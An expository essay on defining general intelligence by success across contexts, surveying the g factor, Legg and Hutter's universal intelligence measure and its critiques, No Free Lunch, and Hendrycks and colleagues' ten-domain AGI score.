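# Defining General Intelligence as Success Across Contexts: Consistency, Flexibility and Adaptability

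## What does it mean to define general intelligence by success across contexts?

General intelligence is competence at many kinds of task rather than one. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s, but neither group has settled on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy.

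Under one long-standing family of definitions, a person, an animal or a machine has general intelligence if it succeeds in many different contexts, where a context is a task together with the environment in which someone attempts it. Only the results count, so it does not matter whether the system runs on neurons or silicon, reasons step by step or looks its answers up, or has an inner life.

The simplest version in Legg and Hutter's collection comes from the computer scientist Hassan Masum, who called "doing well at a broad range of tasks" an empirical definition of intelligence. It is empirical because anyone can check whether something meets it by setting tasks and counting successes. The same method works for a child, a crow and a computer program, whereas a definition based on brain tissue could not cover all three. Legg and Hutter similarly define intelligence in terms of achieving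 goals in a wide range of environments. The working definition in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is of the same kind, and it excludes narrow specialists without specifying what a system must be made of or how it must work.

### Mental tests and the g factor

The classic wording comes from Rudolf Pintner of Ohio State University, who wrote in 1921 that intelligence seems to include "the capacity for getting along well in all sorts of situations". He was contributing to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. Just before that sentence, he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations. Just after it, he added ease in breaking old habits and suggested that all this rests on a nervous system that is easy to modify. Pintner therefore did not hold that only results count, and quoting the formula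 alone leaves out both adaptation to new situations and his guess at the biological cause.

By then psychologists already had a statistical reason to speak of general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. He attributed much of this correlation to a single statistical factor, which he named g. The pattern has held up well across test batteries and populations. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores, and the g factors from independently built batteries correlate with one another above 0.95.

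Researchers compute g from the differences between people, so it does not measure how general a person is.

Suppose four people take an arithmetic test and a vocabulary test, each marked out of ten. They score 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, and 8 and 8. The correlation between the tests is 1, the highest possible. If a fifth person then scores 8 in arithmetic and 2 in vocabulary, the correlation drops to 0.47. The first four people haven't changed, but the correlation describes the whole group, which now includes the fifth person.

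A perfect correlation is also compatible with very uneven individual abilities. If three people score 1, 2 and 3 in arithmetic and 7, 8 and 9 in vocabulary, the correlation is again 1, yet all three are good with words and poor with numbers (assuming a mark on one test is worth a mark on the other, which is a large assumption). Psychologists do estimate a g score for each person, but it measures the person's standing relative to other people on whatever the tests have in common, not the breadth of their abilities. The correlation itself can't be computed for one person or one AI system alone.

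Some of Pintner's fellow contributors doubted the single factor. Colvin, a psychologist at Brown University, took general intelligence to be an average of many abilities that correlate positively but far from perfectly, and concluded that tests should explore as many of them as possible. Thorndike, in his contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, pointed out that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles. A tester who wants to make claims about general ability therefore needs a wide sample of tasks, with sensible weights, and should claim only as much as the score can predict. Thorndike thought that a twelve-year-old's score on the tests of the day would predict his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines, crops and merchandise less accurately, and his dealings with people perhaps less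 accurately still. He held that assuming the tests had measured one general power in the boy meant ignoring everything known about how the intellect is organised. His position is much closer than Pintner's paragraph to the definition by results, because it relies on a weighted sample of tasks without committing to a view of what lies inside the person.

### Narrow and general AI

AI researchers had no population of machines to correlate. They had programs, and each program did one thing.

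The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early attempt to build a program that could solve problems in more than one subject. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed it in 1957, and Newell and Simon described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS treated a problem as the task of turning one expression into another by permitted rules, much as a pupil turns one side of an equation into the other. The part of the program that handled goals and subgoals could then be separate from the facts of any particular subject, so in principle the same solver could work on algebra or logic.

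John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, made generality the theme of his 1971 Turing Award lecture. His draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), contrasts programs that play chess or prove theorems with "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". It also credits Alan Turing with laying the groundwork in 1950, when he accepted a machine's ability to pass for human over a teletype line as sufficient for intelligence and so separated the technical problem from the philosophical one. Turing's criterion is based on results, but in a single, very demanding context.

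McCarthy never published the lecture. When he returned to the subject under the same title in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986), he found the problem almost as unsolved as before. GPS was the first system to separate problem-solving from subject matter, but it failed as a general solver because most problems do not come as expressions to transform, and most useful knowledge does not fit into rules for transforming them. In other programs, a small addition to the underlying idea often meant rewriting everything, starting with the data structures. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness, but it had no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow within the body.

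MYCIN is a typical example of narrow AI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the opposite term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in a 1997 article. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who learned of that article only later, made it the title of a 2005 book, from which the term spread. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) recalls that the term appealed partly because it echoed general intelligence in psychology. He says that a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its context or specification changes a little, whereas a general system makes the adjustment itself. He adds that no real system, including a human being, will be general without limit, since time and memory are finite.

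### Several criteria under one name

Getting along well in all sorts of situations turns out to involve several different things, and they come apart in quite ordinary cases.

Breadth is how many different kinds of context a system succeeds in, while capability is how difficult the tasks it can solve are. A chess program on a phone is capable but has almost no breadth. It beats nearly every human at chess but cannot play draughts. Thorndike (1920) described a human example, an asylum inmate who was helpless in most matters but played a first-rate game of chess. A kitchen voice assistant has more breadth but less capability. It sets timers, reports the weather, plays songs and adds milk to the shopping list, none of which is hard. Most people would probably call the chess program more intelligent and the assistant more general, and the phrase "general intelligence" combines these two judgements.

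A system is even, or consistent across domains, if it is not far weaker in any one domain than in the others. A pupil who gets top marks in nine subjects but cannot add fractions has breadth without evenness. This mix of very high and very low scores is called a jagged profile. Evenness does not imply high ability, since a pupil with middling marks in every subject is also even. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) bases its whole account on evenness. It takes from human intelligence testing the idea that general intelligence means adequacy in every core faculty, because an extreme deficit in one, such as memory, usually impairs the person as a whole. That observation is about people, whose faculties depend on each other. A machine with poor arithmetic can call a calculator, so the same gap may impair it much less, though it may impair it just as much where no calculator is available.

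In everyday use, "consistency" also covers reliability within a task, meaning that the system succeeds again when someone repeats the task or rewords it trivially. A pocket calculator is highly reliable but has almost no breadth. The kitchen assistant may have breadth but still be unreliable, if it responds to "set a timer for ten minutes" but not to "ten minutes on the timer, please". A system can also be unreliable even if it performs equally well in every domain, for example by succeeding only seven times out of ten in each.

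Flexibility means that one system handles a broad category of tasks without its makers redesigning it. This requirement distinguishes a flexible system from a versatile maker. A software firm that writes separate programs for payroll, stock control and hotel bookings handles a wide range of tasks, but only by doing new engineering for each new kind of customer. McCarthy described a subtler case in the rule-based programs of his day, which used the same goal-seeking mechanism for all kinds of problems but needed a person to supply new rules for each. A car's navigation system is flexible within route-finding. It can find a route between any two addresses on its maps, including one that avoids motorways or a closed bridge, without any change to its code.

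However, the same navigation system will never learn the roads of a country that its maps leave out, no matter how long its owner drives there. It lacks adaptability, which is the ability to become competent at tasks that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. A good apprentice mechanic, by contrast, can do almost nothing on her first day in a garage, but in a year or two she will be repairing models that did not exist when she started. A test of breadth on that first day would rank her below any decent diagnostic computer and would not measure the adaptability that makes her worth hiring.

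Colvin saw this difficulty in 1921. He equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and observed that the tests mostly measured what people had already learned. Inferring capacity from those results is sound only if everyone taking the test has had the same opportunity to learn. That is roughly true of children in one school but not of a child and a machine trained on a library of text, so a high score for the machine leaves its adaptability unknown. Goertzel judged the chatbots of mid-2023 in a similar way. In his view they were narrow, but users did not notice because the range of tasks they were confined to was so wide compared with any one person's mind.

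### What the definition leaves open

A competing view is that intelligence is an inner property that explains success. Legg and Hutter's collection includes a version from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who describes intelligence as a general factor running through all types of performance. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) call this view realism and contrast it with generality. Realists treat good results only as evidence of intelligence, while generality equates intelligence with the scope of the performance.

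People who define general intelligence by results still disagree about which contexts count. A history teacher may be brilliant on the causes of a war and unable to answer a question about physics. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects to adding up results over all environments, because nobody can list them all, let alone test someone in each. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort existing definitions by whether they demand success at anything, at anything important, at anything humans can do, or only at the important things humans can do. They argue that humans are not general when measured against everything, since even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with the best computers. Measuring humans only against what humans can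 do makes them general by definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as cheating.

Even once the contexts are fixed, a definition must specify whether success has to be even across them or whether a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. It must also set the difficulty of the tasks, since the kitchen assistant would do very well if they were all easy, and whether a system has to succeed once, nine times in ten, or every time. Goldfeder and colleagues also divide definitions by whether a system must be able to do the tasks out of the box or must be able to learn them, while the AI researcher François Chollet goes by how efficiently it acquires new skills. Whether the apprentice or the navigation system ranks higher depends on which criterion is used. If a machine does succeed nearly everywhere, it is still an open question whether one ability explains its successes,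 as Spearman thought was true of people, or many separate ones.

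## Which contexts count?

The broadest view counts all contexts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn this definition into a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate.

### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward replaces instructions, which a rat or a simple program couldn't understand, just as treats do in animal training. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every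 time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter then combine the agent's results in all environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An environment may include chance events.
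- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, known as the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost never has a program much shorter than itself.
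- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, and the explorer only overtakes it after round 640. Which is better depends on how patient the judge is. Legg and Hutter didn't want a setting for patience in a definition of intelligence, so they capped the total reward from each environment at 1. How much early success counts then depends on how quickly the environment's rewards shrink.

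The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many and the total would be unusable. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, based on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. If an intelligence test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but the tester would mark 58 wrong. An agent likewise never knows for certain which environment it is in, so it has to guess, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards simple guesses on average.

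Legg and Hutter judge an agent's intelligence by its expected success over all the environments it might be in, so a single lucky or unlucky result is weak evidence of it. They imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" For twelve rounds, "yes" has won the note. In the thirteenth, unknown to the player, "yes" will get the player shot. Legg and Hutter hold that "yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though a dim player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and live.

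Specialists generally do badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in one environment and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation, picks the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. That ranking seems fair as a judgment of generality, because Deep Blue would need human engineers to adapt it to a change in the rules of chess.

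However, Deep Blue's score is low partly because chess has a tiny weight. If the shortest description of chess were 1,000 bits long, its weight would have about 300 zeros after the decimal point. An agent could then fail completely at chess, or at running a hospital, with almost no effect on its score. Legg and Hutter note that the shortest programs contribute by far the most to the sum. The measure therefore mostly reflects performance in very simple contexts, even though it covers every context in principle.

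To see how the sum behaves, suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and that two agents earn the following rewards.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist | Even performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.241 | 0.203 |

The specialist scores higher, although it does badly in two of the three environments. It would still score higher with no reward in B and C, since 0.9 × 1/4 is 0.225. So a definition of general intelligence that uses a weighted average allows very uneven performance. An agent has to perform evenly only when its total is near the maximum. The maximum total here is 0.406, and an agent that reaches 0.400 must earn at least 0.975 in A, 0.95 in B and 0.8 in C.

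Now suppose A takes 5 bits to describe and C takes 2. The agents and their rewards are the same, but the specialist's total falls to 0.066 while the even performer's stays at 0.203. The ranking therefore depends on the weights as much as on the agents' behavior.

### The reference machine

A different reference machine could produce that swap. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, just as a recipe is shorter in a cookbook that has already explained how to make a white sauce. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a constant. Theorists can ignore this constant for many purposes, but in the example three bits were enough to reverse the ranking, and a translator between two real programming languages is far longer than that.

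Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and reported that their rankings of simple agents were not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the universal weights. No computer can run AIXI, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction, as long as the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

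Leike and Hutter rigged the measure against AIXI by adding one environment. There, the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Suppose this environment gets 99 per cent of the weight and the old ones share the remaining 1 per cent in their former proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new measure is formally as universal as the old one. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a related construction, Leike and Hutter could bring the score of any computable policy, including "do nothing", as close to the maximum as they liked. They concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

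Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because a program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence sees the true symbol whatever it guessed. A bad starting assumption therefore causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that acts never sees the results of the actions it avoids. If its starting weights make opening some door look deadly, it may never open the door and so never discover the mistake.

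Excluding rigged machines as unnatural requires a definition of a natural machine, and no one has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs should count as unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the long-run average he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short translator to or from some standard machine, but this takes the standard machine for granted. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) ends with the same problem.

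Requiring translators to be short may not exclude many bad machines. One of the bad machines described by Leike and Hutter makes AIXI follow a given policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some minimum. If that minimum is a hundredth of the maximum, seven extra bits are enough to simulate the ordinary machine on the bad one. The translator in the opposite direction must describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

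A different remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with an added exploration component that approaches the best possible performance over time, on average, whatever the reference machine. However, it must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to think are dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* doubts that a forced learning period would be enough, because a bad set of starting assumptions can include disasters that arrive only after the period ends. Exploration also improves the agent without changing the measure, so the ranking of two agents can still reverse when the weights change.

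Another, more basic objection is to Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in a wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as a basis for the formula. This seems right about the weights, at least for anyone who wants to know what a system can be trusted to do, because an environment with a short description may be rare, and success in it may not matter to anyone.

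One could compare agents without weighting environments by calling one agent more general than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent is more general than any other by this definition, so even an agent that does nothing is unbeaten. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another environment does the reverse.

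A practical test can only approximate the formula, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach its value but never be sure of having reached it. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random and testing the agent on a large sample, but someone still has to choose the language used to generate them.

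### No Free Lunch

When all possible problems are weighted equally, which might seem fairer if unequal weights are arbitrary, every method does equally well on average. David Wolpert and William Macready published this result for optimisation in 1997 as the No Free Lunch theorems, which have counterparts in learning theory.

For example, a learner might see the first two symbols of a three-symbol string of 0s and 1s and have to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. Each opening pair begins two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every rule, whether "repeat the last symbol" or "switch to the other symbol", is right for exactly four strings.

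The tie disappears when the weights differ. If 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as each of the other six strings, repeating is right two times in three and switching one time in three. Equal weights also describe a very odd world. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, so an average over all long strings is mostly an average over noise, with nothing to learn. The theorems show that no learner is better than another without some assumption about the problems it will meet, but they don't rule out a single system that does well at a great many of the problems people have.

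Bruce Edmonds has argued that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because they weight environments unequally. But this also means that one agent can outscore another only because of the unequal weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that the scores depend heavily on which weights are chosen.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that a definition covering everything computable sets an infeasible goal, partly because of No Free Lunch and partly because resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has next to none for each, so a specialist should beat it. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures through design and training aimed at that one problem.

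No Free Lunch doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it concerns a uniform average, and Legg and Hutter's scale can rank agents even if no buildable agent scores near the top. The argument about energy is better, but it assumes that tasks have nothing in common. A child doesn't have to learn to read separately for recipes, contracts and railway timetables. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How much a system gives up by being general is therefore an empirical question. AlphaFold is good evidence that a specialist can do best at its own task, but it provides little evidence about how well one system could do a thousand other tasks.

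Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, notes that a sufficiently rich class of tasks includes undecidable problems. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this correctly every time, however much energy it has. No machine could therefore meet a definition that required success at every task, so the definition has to restrict which tasks count. Majumdar argues that the substance of the definition then lies entirely in that restriction.

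### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar's own proposal makes the restriction explicit by requiring anyone who calls a system generally intelligent to specify a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and limits on computation, memory, time and other resources. Majumdar holds that without these the statement is undefined, and so neither true nor false.

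Nine conditions then depend on those choices. The breadth condition requires the system to have a high probability of reaching a set score on a randomly drawn task, for example a score of at least 0.7 on at least 95 per cent of draws. Others require it to adapt within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine tasks it can already do, and maintain its performance when testers vary a task slightly.

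Majumdar uses this set-up to prove that a system can have general intelligence under one distribution and lack it under another. The proof is less impressive than the conclusion because it uses two distributions that each contain a single task, one the system does well and one it does badly. Likewise, a candidate who knows French but no German will pass a French exam and fail a German one, but nobody would use either exam to test general ability. The theorem doesn't show how much the verdict would vary between two broad and sensible selections of tasks, which is what a buyer or regulator would want to know.

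Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's generality, as long as there is some task it fails. But the proof only covers changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of draws and a system fails on 1 per cent. Just over 4 per cent of the probability would have to shift to a task that the system always fails before it stopped counting as general. The fragility of a system's generality therefore depends on the margin by which it passed, and only a system already at the limit can lose its generality through an arbitrarily small change.

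A third result bears directly on uniform success. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the average score a system is guaranteed to reach, whatever probabilities anyone assigns to the tasks, is its score on its worst task, because someone could assign all the probability to that task. In the three-environment example, the specialist is guaranteed 0.1 and the even performer 0.5, and changing the reference machine affects neither figure.

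Majumdar takes this as a reason always to name a distribution. It could equally be a reason to do without one, by fixing a list of contexts and requiring a good score in each. This is the strictest form of uniform success, and it depends entirely on which contexts are listed. Majumdar points out a weakness of such worst-case standards, which is that adding one task the system can't do lowers the result to that task's score. Such a standard is usable only if there is a principled reason to leave some contexts off the list.

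### The contexts that people handle

The most popular approach is to count the contexts people can manage, because humans are the model for general intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues test AI systems in ten domains of human cognition and compare them with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter limits the contexts further, to economically valuable work. Human contexts have a great practical advantage, because examiners, employers and teachers already know how to set tasks in them.

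They also bring problems that a list of computable environments avoids. "Human" can mean an average adult, an expert, or all humans combined. Nobody is at once a surgeon, a plumber and a chess grandmaster, so requiring a system to do everything that some human can do would set a standard no individual has met. Majumdar similarly objects that people differ so much in upbringing, education and tools that there is no fixed human level to compare a machine with.

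Tests designed for people can mislead too when they are given to machines. Legg and Hutter observe that a program with separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Psychologists can assume that the people they test aren't built this way, but an examiner can't assume that a machine that succeeds on the sampled tasks will succeed on the rest.

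Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the human answer as circular. They apply this criticism to two claims that people often confuse. One is that an ordinary educated adult has a wide range of skills, such as planning, walking and abstract thought. The other is that humanity can train someone to do any task.

Goldfeder and colleagues challenge the first claim with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and much easier for computers. This would be puzzling if the tasks people find easy were truly simple. They explain it by evolution, which made people good at what they needed to survive but left them poor judges of difficulty. They challenge the second claim with the example of Carlsen. He plays chess at the limit of human adaptation, but it is no longer hard to write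 a much stronger program. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than humans.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to this argument on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk endorsed the reply. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

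Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it were, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they could handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Hassabis's argument depends heavily on its conditions. Suppose a chess program stronger than Carlsen needs a billion elementary steps to choose a move. A patient person with unlimited paper could work through the same steps by hand, taking about 32 years at one step a second. In that sense every literate adult can play better chess than Carlsen, but this is not what people mean by being good at chess. The criterion is also too broad, because an old home computer with unlimited extra memory is a Turing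 machine as well. Hassabis would presumably reply that the brain learns, whereas the home computer has to be programmed. That difference is real and probably the important one, but equivalence to a Turing machine does not establish it.

The argument from the vast number of possible problems sets too strict a standard. There are 2^1024 functions that assign a yes or a no to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, a number with 309 digits. With twenty facts, the number has more than 300,000 digits. No brain or data centre can represent more than a tiny fraction of these functions. If general intelligence requires a substantial share of all possible functions, nothing finite will ever have it, so the argument doesn't identify a limit specific to humans. Most of these functions are also as patternless as the random strings that No Free Lunch averages over.

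Carlsen's case concerns capability more than breadth. A person can learn chess and play it well enough to beat nearly everyone, so chess is a context that humans handle, even if machines handle it better. If success meant matching the best machine, humans would have become less general when chess computers overtook them, even though humans themselves hadn't changed. Moravec's paradox is also weak evidence against human generality. It shows that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to computational difficulty, but people can still both walk and play chess.

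Echolocation is closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues need, since humans lack a bat's equipment for it. Still, some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Reading, calculus, driving and plumbing did not exist when the human brain evolved. People surely do these things using older abilities, such as sight, planning and tool use. But if the evolved range includes everything people have since learned, the claim is true by definition, and Goldfeder and colleagues have made the mistake they criticize in others.

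The two camps disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both accept that people can learn a very wide variety of things, and Goldfeder and colleagues would even make learning useful tasks quickly the goal of AI research. Humans are more general than any other animal across the tasks of human life, including newly invented ones, but nothing is general across all possible functions. Neither side offers evidence about the cases in between, which are environments that have regularities but that humans never meet. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected people to cope with extremely simple environments of this kind. They were unsure about more complex ones because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they thought it difficult to know without experiments.

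### Intelligence bound to its context

A more radical position holds that no ability can be general in itself. On this view, intelligence is a fit between a system and its surroundings, so it is incoherent to call a system generally intelligent without naming those surroundings. Majumdar reaches this conclusion through the mathematics of distributions, but some of the best support comes from animals.

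Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some kinds of relationship much more easily through smell than through their other senses. Rats would therefore appear to learn more slowly in an experiment that used only pictures than in one that used odours, and neither result would be a better measure of the rat's intelligence as such. There is also no neutral goal on which to compare species. Legg and Hutter joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the measure were the number of offspring. Goldfeder and colleagues add the ecological argument that an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them.

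These cases do show that a bare score can mislead, and that a tester has to say which contexts the score covers. Calling "general" incoherent is a much stronger claim. A watch is waterproof only down to a certain depth, so "waterproof" is incomplete without a number. The word is still meaningful to buyers, who check the back of the watch for the depth. "General" could work in the same way, with a list of contexts in place of the depth.

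The comparison with watches is limited because contexts, unlike depths, don't lie on a single line. Of two watches with different depth ratings, the one with the higher rating can be used everywhere the other can, and deeper. We can sometimes rank systems in the same way, without weighting the contexts. If one system handles every context on a list that another handles, and some more, it is the more general of the two on that list. But a rat that learns best from smells and a monkey that learns best from pictures can't be ranked this way, because each succeeds where the other struggles. To rank them, someone has to decide how much weight to give success with pictures relative to success with smells.

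## Can strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

Schools can rank pupils by adding up their marks, so a top mark in history can offset a poor one in chemistry. An AI test with a fixed list of domains can add up scores in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities, and turns this definition into a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

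### Ten domains of human ability

Hendrycks and colleagues take their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many different tests and grouped those on which the same people tended to do well. The map has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a series of shapes. The middle level contains about sixteen broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and the top level is g. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow this scheme.

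The AI version has ten domains, each worth 10 points. It leaves out movement and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. It also leaves out specialised professional skills, so a system's score does not predict how many jobs it could do.

The framework describes tasks that anyone can give to a system and grade. To earn the points for common sense, a system without web search must score more than 85 per cent on a published test of everyday physics and more than 80 per cent on one of everyday morality, with no partial credit. In physics, it needs the top grade in two of the Advanced Placement exams that American school pupils take. In writing, 4 out of 6 on the essay prompts of a graduate admissions test is enough. Testers should also reword questions to check that the system has not memorised the answers. The tests of long-term memory come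 after a delay. For example, a user might ask the system to summarise the ending of a novel draft it read the day before. Some descriptions are more precise than others, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may give different scores.

Using an existing theory has a clear advantage because psychologists drew up its list of domains before anyone knew how AI systems would perform on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system therefore can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset. The paper also notes that breadth here means covering the listed domains and doesn't include transfer to new conditions.

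Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
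| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
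| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These results date from 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so they illustrate the method better than they describe current AI. GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

### What an average allows

A plain average gives the same total, 57 per cent, to a system that scores 57 per cent in all ten domains and to one that scores 95 per cent in six and nothing in the other four. This happens because points gained in any domain offset an equal number lost in any other. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along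 with the total.

As with Legg and Hutter's weighted sum, a total near the maximum leaves little room for unevenness. With ten equally weighted domains, a system can average 90 per cent with a zero in one of them, but an average of 99 requires at least 90 in every domain, and an average of 100 requires a perfect score in all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100 per cent, so their definition doesn't let a strong domain make up for a weak one. Their partial scores do, which means that objections to averaging apply to statements such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway there" and not to the definition itself.

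A system with a perfect score can still have gaps within a domain. It gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. Two subjects out of four are enough in history, and two out of five in social science. So a system could reach 100 per cent while knowing almost no biology. This is a reasonable rule for a test based on educated adults, few of whom would do well in all three sciences. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose to require evenness between science and history and not between physics and biology.

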